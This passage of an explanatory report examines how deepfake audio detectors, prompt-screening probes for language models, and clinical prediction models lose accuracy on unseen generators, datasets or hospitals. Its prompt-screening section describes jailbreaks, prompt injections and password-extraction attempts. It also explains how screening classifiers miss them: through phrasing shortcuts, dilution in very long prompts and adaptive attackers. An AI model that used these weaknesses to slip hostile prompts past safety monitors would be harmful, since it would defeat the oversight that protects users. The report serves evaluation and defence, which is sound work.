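If developers know which program made each fake, they can run a leave-one-domain-out test with generators as the domains. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) did this for music in *Echoes*. They had 12 music generators imitate 300 genuine songs, producing 4,468 fake tracks. Because the real and fake tracks have similar styles, a classifier is less likely to use style as a shortcut. For each generator, they trained a simple classifier on top of a frozen speech model, using genuine songs and the other 11 generators' fakes. They then tested it on new genuine songs and the held-out generator's fakes. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on all 12 generators and measured its error on each one separately.

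| Generator | Equal error rate, seen in training | Equal error rate, unseen | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm | 8.95% | 11.38% | 2.43 |
| Suno | 13.45% | 16.45% | 3.00 |
| MusicGen | 12.62% | 22.81% | 10.19 |
| Mubert | 21.69% | 33.16% | 11.47 |
| Mean of all 12 | 15.06% | 22.33% | 7.27 |

Detection worsened by only 2 to 3 points for three generators when they were left out of training, but by 10 to 11 points for four others. The error on a generator seen in training is a poor guide to how much detection will worsen without it. Suno and MusicGen were about equally easy to detect after training on them, but leaving out MusicGen worsened detection more than three times as much as leaving out Suno. Pascu and colleagues think that the traces a generator leaves carry over within some families of generators but not to others. If so, developers should test detectors by holding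 out whole families rather than single generators.

When a test leaves out one generator, the real songs still come from the same archive as those used in training. Tests across datasets change both the real and the fake songs. A classifier trained on SONICS, another dataset of real and fake music, had an error rate of 4.8% on new SONICS tracks and an average of 30.6% on three other datasets. A classifier trained on Echoes had an error rate of 15.3% on Echoes and 21.1% on other datasets. New generators were not the only cause of these increases. A classifier trained on a dataset called AIME had an error rate of 30.7% on Echoes, even though six of AIME's seven generator families also appear in Echoes, sometimes in different versions.

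### Replayed speech

A criminal can play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a telephone, which masks the traces of synthesis with echoes and noise. The EchoFake dataset contains genuine speech, fake speech, and replayed versions of both. It counts replayed genuine speech as fake because a criminal could play a recording of a real customer to a bank.

The best of three detectors trained on the EchoFake dataset had an equal error rate of 0.27% with familiar speakers, generators and devices, and 11.86% when the speakers, generators, rooms and devices were all new. The new generators accounted for little of the increase. The detector caught 99.7% of the new fakes and 97% of the replayed fakes, but only 68% of the replayed genuine speech, and it wrongly rejected 12% of the ordinary genuine speech.

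The same detectors did much worse when Zhang and colleagues trained them on three older datasets, with an average error rate of 48% on the new conditions. Some of this comes from the labels, because a third of the "fake" clips in this test are replayed genuine speech, which a detector that has learned to spot only synthetic speech wouldn't be expected to reject. A detector that recognised all synthetic speech but couldn't tell replayed from ordinary genuine speech would have an equal error rate of 25%, rejecting a quarter of the genuine clips and accepting three quarters of the replayed ones, which make up a quarter of all the fakes. The other 23 points need another explanation, such as unfamiliar generators and devices.

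### How pooling distorts the equal error rate

Test sets for fake speech often combine many generators and report one equal error rate. Suppose a bank tests a detector on 1,000 genuine calls, 9,900 fakes from generator A and 100 from generator B. At one threshold, the detector rejects 2% of the genuine calls and misses 2% of A's fakes and 60% of B's. It misses 198 + 60 = 258 of the 10,000 fakes, or 2.6%. The pooled equal error rate must lie between 2% and 2.6%, because a slightly stricter threshold would raise the false alarm rate and lower the miss rate until they met. The bank would report an error rate of under 3% for a detector that misses 60% of B's fakes at the original threshold.

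Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) show the effect on real scores in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. When they paired one subset of recordings with a second, the threshold for the equal error rate was −3.78. Replacing the second subset with a third gave a threshold of 1.95, while using all three gave −3.67, close to the first value. As they cut the second subset to 10% and then 1% of its size, the threshold moved towards 1.95. The threshold therefore depends partly on the number of clips from each source.

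Kwok and colleagues propose calculating an equal error rate for each combination of generator and type of genuine ("bona fide") speech. They combined 164 generators with nine types of genuine speech, including meetings, audiobooks and interviews, which gives 1,476 error rates for each detector. For each type of speech, they report the average and maximum error rates across the generators. The table shows results for five of the nine types and two of the three detectors they tested.

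| Genuine speech | Wav2Vec-Conformer, average | Wav2Vec-Conformer, maximum | Wav2Vec-SCL, average | Wav2Vec-SCL, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 1% | 40% | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5% | 85% | 3% | 43% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 11% | 94% | 14% | 90% |
| Social media | 12% | 93% | 8% | 65% |
| Interviews (AV-Deepfake-1M) | 22% | 98% | 12% | 72% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the genuine speech. Testing only on news sentences would have given both detectors an average error of 1%. Across all nine types, the three detectors had average error rates of 8% to 11%, and their maximum error rates averaged 64% to 87%.

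An equal error rate above 50% is worse than guessing. At 98%, the detector rated nearly all of one generator's fakes as more genuine than the genuine interviews. It distinguished the two sets of recordings but reversed the labels. The difference it detected may not come from synthesis, because in many of these pairs the fake and genuine speech come from different collections, with different microphones and background noise. Kwok and colleagues suggest that fast speech and noisy public places made the interviews difficult.

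### When the maximum is the right summary

Kwok and colleagues justify the maximum by how attackers behave. Criminals who want to fool the bank can try several generators and keep the one that works, so the other 163 matter little once they have found it. The maximum is the right summary if attackers can use any generator and find out which one succeeds, but it is too pessimistic if they can't test their fakes or if the most successful generator can't imitate the customer's voice. A streaming service that wants to estimate how much of its new music is synthetic should instead weight each generator by its share of uploads.

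The highest miss rate across generators is mostly noise when there are few clips per generator, for the same reason that a worst-domain score tends to be too low. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the fakes from each of 164 generators in the long run. The highest measured miss rate will be about 13% with 600 clips per generator and about 31% with 20, even though no generator is harder to detect than the others. Kwok and colleagues released 600 clips per generator, and most of the generators in their full test have more, so chance can't explain maximums of 64% to 98%. But a single set of faulty files could produce a rate that high. Evaluators can check by making new clips with the worst generator, listening to some of them and measuring the error again.

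The maximum also tends to rise, and can never fall, as evaluators add generators, so the worst result among Echoes' 12 generators is not comparable with the worst among 164. Each equal error rate in the grid has its own threshold, but the bank has to use one threshold for every caller. The bank therefore also needs to know what share of each generator's fakes its detector misses at that threshold.

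## Screening malicious prompts, and tracing why the classifiers fail on new data

If the bank's assistant runs on a large language model, the bank also has to screen the text that reaches the model. A screening classifier labels each input as malicious or harmless before the model acts on it. Malicious inputs include direct requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (attempts to make a model follow an outsider's instructions) and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords. Developers usually train the classifier on pooled public datasets, but attackers' prompts may not resemble the examples in those datasets.

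Many of these classifiers are linear probes. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model alone. A probe costs very little to run because the model computes the activations anyway. Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

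### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear probes on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out. Six contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. He first ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, shuffling the prompts so that every dataset appeared in training. He then ran a leave-one-domain-out test, holding out each dataset in turn and training on the others.

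Fomin's main probe read 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points and was largest for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B. For the models other than Llama, he chose which layer to read by accuracy on the held-out datasets. This is a form of oracle selection, so their true gaps may be slightly larger.

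The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on four of the datasets. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed prompts) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
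| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| SafeGuard (mixed prompts) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

A probe trained without the Enron emails flagged 17% of them as malicious, which would make it useless for screening a company's mail.

The overall gap of 8.4 points looks small next to these losses because some harmless datasets are easy under either test. Dolly and OpenOrca consist of everyday instructions, and the probe classified 99.6% and 98.0% of their prompts correctly even when it had not trained on those datasets. Accuracy on them could therefore have fallen by at most 0.4 and 2.0 points. The two datasets supply more than a third of the harmless prompts, so they appear in more than a third of the pairs the AUC compares. On the six datasets where Fomin could compare accuracy directly, the average loss was 14 points.

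Weighting the average differently does not reveal the problem either. Held-out accuracy was 81.8% weighted by prompts and 80.6% with datasets counted equally, but it ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. HarmBench and AdvBench both contain harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench. Results on the same dataset also varied between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

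### Looking for the cause

Fomin suspected that the probes were using a shortcut. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a probe can classify them all correctly by recognising the dataset's format, much as a pneumonia classifier can rely on identifying the hospital. He looked for this in three ways.

First, he trained a second classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. Its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Llama's autoencoder had 131,072 features, with an average of 47 active per token. The dataset classifier was right 96.6% of the time with these features and 89.1% with the raw activations that the main probe uses. Guessing would give 5.6%.

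A high score on a check like this doesn't show that the probe uses a shortcut. The dataset classifier may succeed partly by using features that a good probe should also use. Most of the datasets hold only one class, so knowing whether a prompt is malicious rules out several sources. Running the check within one class, as Datta and Miranda Soberanis did with their blood dataset, would have removed this advantage.

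Next, Fomin compared each feature's weight with and without each dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature *j* when the classifier trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's coefficient retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight drops to 0.1 without Mosscap, but stays at 1.8 or above when any other dataset is missing. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of its apparent value came from Mosscap. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights for each model, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B.

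Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. These six looked like real signs of an attack, and only removing a dataset showed that they were shortcuts. One of them lost 97% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was removed.

The share of features counted as shortcuts depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Low retention also may not mean that a feature is a shortcut. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detected such attempts would also lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because few of them would remain in the training data.

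In the third analysis, Fomin used the weights of the dataset classifier to find the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. He subtracted the part of each activation vector that lay along them and tested the probe again on held-out datasets. If those directions had carried only shortcuts, accuracy should have risen, but it fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The effect varied widely between datasets, from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails, to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

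Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack. The 16 dataset directions held 9.2% of the probe's weight, against 0.4% for random directions. But so many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts that even a probe without shortcuts would show some overlap. Separating AdvBench from Dolly, for example, is partly the same task as separating malicious prompts from harmless ones.

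A more direct test was to remove the 14 suspected shortcuts and see whether performance on new data improved. The average AUC over the held-out mixed datasets hardly changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, although one dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. His follow-up study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), says the earlier work found that they do not. That is too strong, because the 14 features are a tiny part of the 131,072, and others could have carried the same information about the source.

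### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to recognise the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that distinguish the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of that size | −0.5 |
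| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the suspected shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they are far smaller than the losses of 17 to 25 points on single datasets. The first remedy was also unstable, raising accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowering it by 9 on another, and its effect varied with the random seed. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist, but his result agrees with DomainBed's finding that specialised methods barely improved on plain training.

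Results on a related task suggest that a better choice of directions could help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deception by a language model. When they kept only a small subset of the main directions in the training activations, the probes did nearly as well on three new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. It is hard to know which directions to keep, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose them by reading the examples that activated each direction most and least. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best achievable result on one dataset, but only 25% on another.

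### Whether the gap is an artefact of the datasets

Datasets with only one class make a shortcut easy to learn and also complicate the measurement. A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores from 17 separate probes. Pooling lowers the AUC if the probes' scores are not comparable, as it did for the command detector on two channels. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so part of the 8.4 points probably reflects shifted scores.

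But the gap remains when one-class datasets are excluded from the test. Fomin compared accuracy on five mixed datasets, leaving out a sixth that was 95% malicious, and found an average loss of 12.5 points. The probes had still trained on the one-class datasets and could have learned shortcuts from them. Training only on mixed datasets would show how much those datasets contribute to the gap.

The datasets may also use different definitions of "malicious". *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which tested Meta's own prompt classifier on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, points out that the same prompt can be harmless in one application and malicious in another. A difference in labelling rules is a concept shift, and a probe can't learn a new dataset's rules from the other datasets. None of Fomin's analyses separates the effect of this shift from the effect of shortcuts.

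Holding out one dataset at a time can also be too easy a test. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and one of them always stays in the training data. When Fomin held out all harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Doing the same for jailbreaks and for injections hidden in outside material changed accuracy by about a point or less. Duplicates may also make held-out accuracy on harmless prompts slightly too high. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, all of them harmless. When one dataset is held out, copies of its prompts can remain in the training data.

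### Independent tests of probes and text classifiers

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so his comparisons of his probe with rival products need the most caution. He writes that, at equal false alarm rates, probes beat Meta's PromptGuard 2 on indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in outside material. But in his own results, at PromptGuard's false alarm rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard caught 37.3% of these injections and the probe caught 20.5%. The gap between the two tests is more credible, because it counts against his own method and he has released the code.

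Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found even larger losses in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one malicious one, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was about 99% or higher in the ordinary test, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught only 29.0% of HarmBench prompts after training on one malicious dataset, and 7.5% after training on another. Fomin's probe on the same model caught 42.8% after training on 16 datasets, so more varied training data probably helps, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

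Wang and colleagues also isolated a cause more directly than Fomin did. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The Llama probe correctly classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o had also rephrased them. The probes had therefore learned a style of phrasing. They also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained dangerous-sounding words. In the ordinary test, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, usually with over 95% accuracy, so that test required little understanding.

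This evidence applies to probes trained on two small datasets. In such data, phrasing separates the classes almost perfectly, and a probe trained on 16 datasets is less likely to rely on phrasing. But when Wang and colleagues asked the language models themselves whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on two malicious and two harmless datasets.

Classifiers that read the text itself can transfer better. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained several on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others. For DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, AUC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, and the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 96% to 91%. But its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were malicious, fell from 98% to 53%.

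Malicious prompts made up 3.5% of the new data, down from 16% in the original data, which lowers precision even if the classifier works equally well. The published figures imply that the false alarm rate also rose, from about 0.4% to 2.9%. At the original rate, precision on the new data would have been about 89%, so the extra false alarms caused most of the fall in precision. Nearly half the alarms were false, which the AUC of 0.976 does not show.

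Zizzo and colleagues doubt that public datasets cover enough kinds of attack to test generalisation. Commercial and open moderation models may also have been trained on these datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of ten such models, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts from outside public benchmarks.

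### Real traffic and very long prompts

Fomin acknowledges that his datasets may not resemble the prompts a deployed system receives, and that the true gap could be larger or smaller. Kramár and colleagues came closer to real conditions. They built probes to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks, and their harmless test data included real user traffic with personal details removed. Some of the training traffic came from one Google product and the test traffic from another.

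A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 13.7% of short malicious prompts and 99.1% of long ones. The researchers could trace the failure on long prompts to this averaging. Those prompts contained a short request among large amounts of computer code, up to about a million tokens, and 100 suspicious tokens have almost no effect on an average over 900,000. The probe's overall test error was only 6.2%, because that figure is a weighted average that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

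A natural fix is to score short stretches of text and take the highest score. With the same kind of linear probe, this reduced the miss rate on long malicious prompts to 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that uses a small neural network and weights the tokens in each stretch. Without training on long prompts, it missed 3.0% of the long malicious prompts and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless ones.

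They also trained another design with and without long prompts. It missed 87.9% of the long malicious prompts when its training left out long prompts and 1.3% when its training included them, so nearly all of its misses were due to unfamiliarity. Adding long prompts made training take 22 times the resources, so a design that doesn't need them is useful.

Neither study shows that a probe would withstand adaptive attackers, who keep changing their prompts until one gets through. Fomin says his test measures a fixed change of data, not resistance to such attackers, and Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce these attackers' success.

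### A better AUC with fewer attacks caught

In their follow-up, David and Fomin tested a way to make probes work better on unseen datasets. They appended a short instruction to each user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They then discarded the instruction so it would not affect the model's answer. They held out each dataset in turn and compared its malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts, so they could compute an AUC even for datasets with only malicious prompts.

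The table shows averages over nine datasets for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of malicious prompts caught at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Instruction added | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 31% |
| Classify the input as A or B | 0.934 | 22% |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |

The two instructions look equally good by AUC, but using the one with meaningless labels caught fewer attacks than using no instruction. AUC also counts thresholds that would produce far too many false alarms for the bank to use. Detection at a single strict threshold is a noisier measure, so David and Fomin trust the direction of these changes more than their size.

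Even detection at a fixed false alarm rate can mislead when averaged over datasets. Asking Qwen3.5-9B for a malicious or benign label raised average detection by 4.5 points, but detection fell from 14.9% to 0.5% on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password. A bank that adopted the instruction for its better average would have lost nearly all its ability to detect those attempts.

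## Medical models at hospitals they were not trained on

Fomin's prompt classifiers may have relied partly on recognising the dataset that a prompt came from, and a medical model can similarly rely on recognising the hospital. Hospitals are easy to tell apart because they use different scanners, stain tissue samples differently and keep records by different rules. They also differ in the patients they treat, how common each disease is, and how early doctors order a test. A model may therefore do well at one new hospital and badly at another.

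### Internal, external and leave-one-site-out validation

Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Developers must split these data by patient to avoid the leakage described earlier. External validation tests the finished model at other hospitals. *From bedside to bench*, an article on clinical prediction research, notes that models often do worse in external validation and that such studies are still fairly rare. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models tested both ways. All six did somewhat worse on outside data, and the largest fall was often in specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom a model correctly classifies as negative.

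Some external tests are less strict than they look. *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images* reports a test of a liver cancer model on the researchers' own slides, which differed from the public training collection in preparation, staining and severity of disease. The researchers used 20% of their slides to adapt the model and tested it on the rest, so the result applies to a model already adapted to their hospital.

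Leave-one-site-out validation is the leave-one-domain-out test with hospitals as the domains. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) applies it to four groups of sepsis patients. To test on each group, the researchers scaled the data, chose the features and tuned the model using only the other three. Like any leave-one-domain-out test, this evaluates a way of building models, so a hospital that wants to buy a particular model needs an external test of that model.

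The result can also depend on which of a model's outputs the researchers examine. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) reports a leave-one-site-out test over eight research centres with 1,945 people. One part of the model ranks patients by how soon they will reach a clinical outcome, and it put 90% to 97% of pairs in the right order at every centre. Another part estimates the starting point of each patient's trajectory, with an R² that ranged from 0.03, which is almost useless, to 0.62. The ranking was weakest at the largest centre, but leaving that centre out removed 41% of the people from the training data, which may be the cause.

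### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The best-known early study of this problem is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

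| Training data | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two columns allow the comparison that Koh and colleagues prefer, between networks tested on the same images. On Mount Sinai images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 lower than the NIH network. Comparing each network's scores across the two hospitals instead would show a loss of 0.055 for the NIH network and 0.085 for the Mount Sinai network, wrongly suggesting that the Mount Sinai network had transferred worse.

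In the most often quoted result, the network trained on both sources scored an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test but 0.815 on Indiana's images. Most of this apparent loss arises because recognising the hospital raised the pooled score. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. When tested on the two hospital systems separately, the network scored 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana. The Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

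Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and confirmed that it could. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The metal tokens mentioned in the first section helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

They then tested whether a difference in disease frequency makes a network use this information. They drew 10,000 patients each from NIH and Mount Sinai and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of the patients from each had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence of a shortcut, because nothing else about the sampling was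 meant to change. The fall is less certain, since each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

These networks are obsolete, but newer models still represent images in ways that reflect which hospital they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks pretrained on images of tissue, finding the images that each network represented most similarly to a given image. In every network except Virchow2, these nearest neighbours shared a hospital more consistently than a type of cancer. Like the dataset checks described earlier, this shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a classifier built on the network will use it.

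### A sepsis alarm and its successor

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, built a model to detect sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

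*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the alarms were correct.

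The change of hospital does not explain the whole difference, because Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alarms that came after a clinician had intervened. Scoring the Michigan patients by Epic's definition as well would have separated the effect of the new hospital from the effect of the new definition. Later tests of the same model elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of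 Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using one clinical definition of sepsis and the scores the model produced in daily use. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

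| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But all four health systems had first fine-tuned the new version on their own records, so the results don't show how it would perform without local adaptation. Even after fine-tuning, a threshold that suits Emory would be much too high for Michigan.

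Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. About 72% of the cases at Emory began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had one. The table's scores therefore don't cover 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, for which the alarm offers no reliable warning.

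### How disease frequency changes the share of false alarms

MetroHealth has the highest AUC in the table, but a larger share of the alarms in Oregon are right. This is possible because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth. If sensitivity is the share of cases that a model catches and f is the frequency of the disease, then

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × f) / (sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)).

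The next table keeps Oregon's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 88%, and changes only the frequency, for 10,000 patients.

| Frequency of sepsis | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 960 | 56% |
| 6.4% (as in Oregon) | 384 | 1,123 | 25% |
| 1.8% (as at MetroHealth) | 108 | 1,178 | 8% |

If the model were equally accurate at both hospitals, about one in two alarms would be correct at the first and one in twelve at the last. At MetroHealth, 20% of alarms are correct because the model's specificity is higher there. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of the alarms would be correct.

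The calculation assumes pure label shift, in which septic patients look the same at every hospital and only their proportion differs. The AUC then stays the same, and a hospital can correct the predicted risks by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% in Oregon would have a risk of about 6% at MetroHealth. But a hospital where a disease is rarer often sees milder or earlier cases, so sensitivity and specificity change and this correction isn't enough.

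### When transfer succeeds

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, stayed accurate at four emergency departments in Ohio. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits there from 2020 and 2021. The model was trained on Duke records from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the preprint of the study, gives AUCs of 0.919 and 0.906 for the two departments attached to hospitals, and 0.960 and 0.928 for the two standalone ones. It gives several figures for the model at Duke, from 0.83 to 0.94, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose or fell slightly in Ohio, but it clearly did not fall far.

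One likely reason is that Valan and colleagues defined sepsis by the same kind of measurements in Ohio as at Duke, such as temperature, heart rate and blood tests, which mean much the same in both places. The evidence is limited because some of the researchers work at the Duke institute that developed the model, all four departments belong to one health system, and the test used old records instead of live data. Despite the good AUCs, the alarms also weren't equally useful in every department. With the threshold set so that 20% of alarms were right, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at the standalone one with the AUC of 0.960, where sepsis was probably rarer.

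Two models can also perform similarly on public data but differ at a new hospital. EAGLE and DeepGEM both use images of lung tumours to predict whether they have a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. EAGLE is a fine-tuned version of Prov-GigaPath, a large pretrained pathology network. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports AUCs of 0.89 for EAGLE and 0.88 for DeepGEM on a public collection of 463 patients. On 1,759 patients from another cancer centre, EAGLE scored 0.83 and DeepGEM 0.68.

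EAGLE's result there is slightly below the 0.861 average its developers report for outside hospitals in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*. They credit the large pretrained network for EAGLE's ability to transfer. They may be right, but comparing two models that also differ in other ways can't establish that.

Models can also transfer better in one direction between two hospitals than in the other. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compares models trained at three Dutch hospitals to predict whether a patient leaving intensive care will die or have to return. At Maasstad, the local model had an AUC of 0.709, and models from the OLVG hospital and Amsterdam University Medical Center scored 0.705 and 0.692. At the Amsterdam centre, the local model scored 0.765, while those from Maasstad and OLVG scored only 0.697 and 0.705. A model trained on data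 from both Maasstad and OLVG reached just 0.711 there. The researchers suggest that Maasstad's patients may resemble a subset of OLVG's. The Amsterdam centre's patients apparently differ from both.

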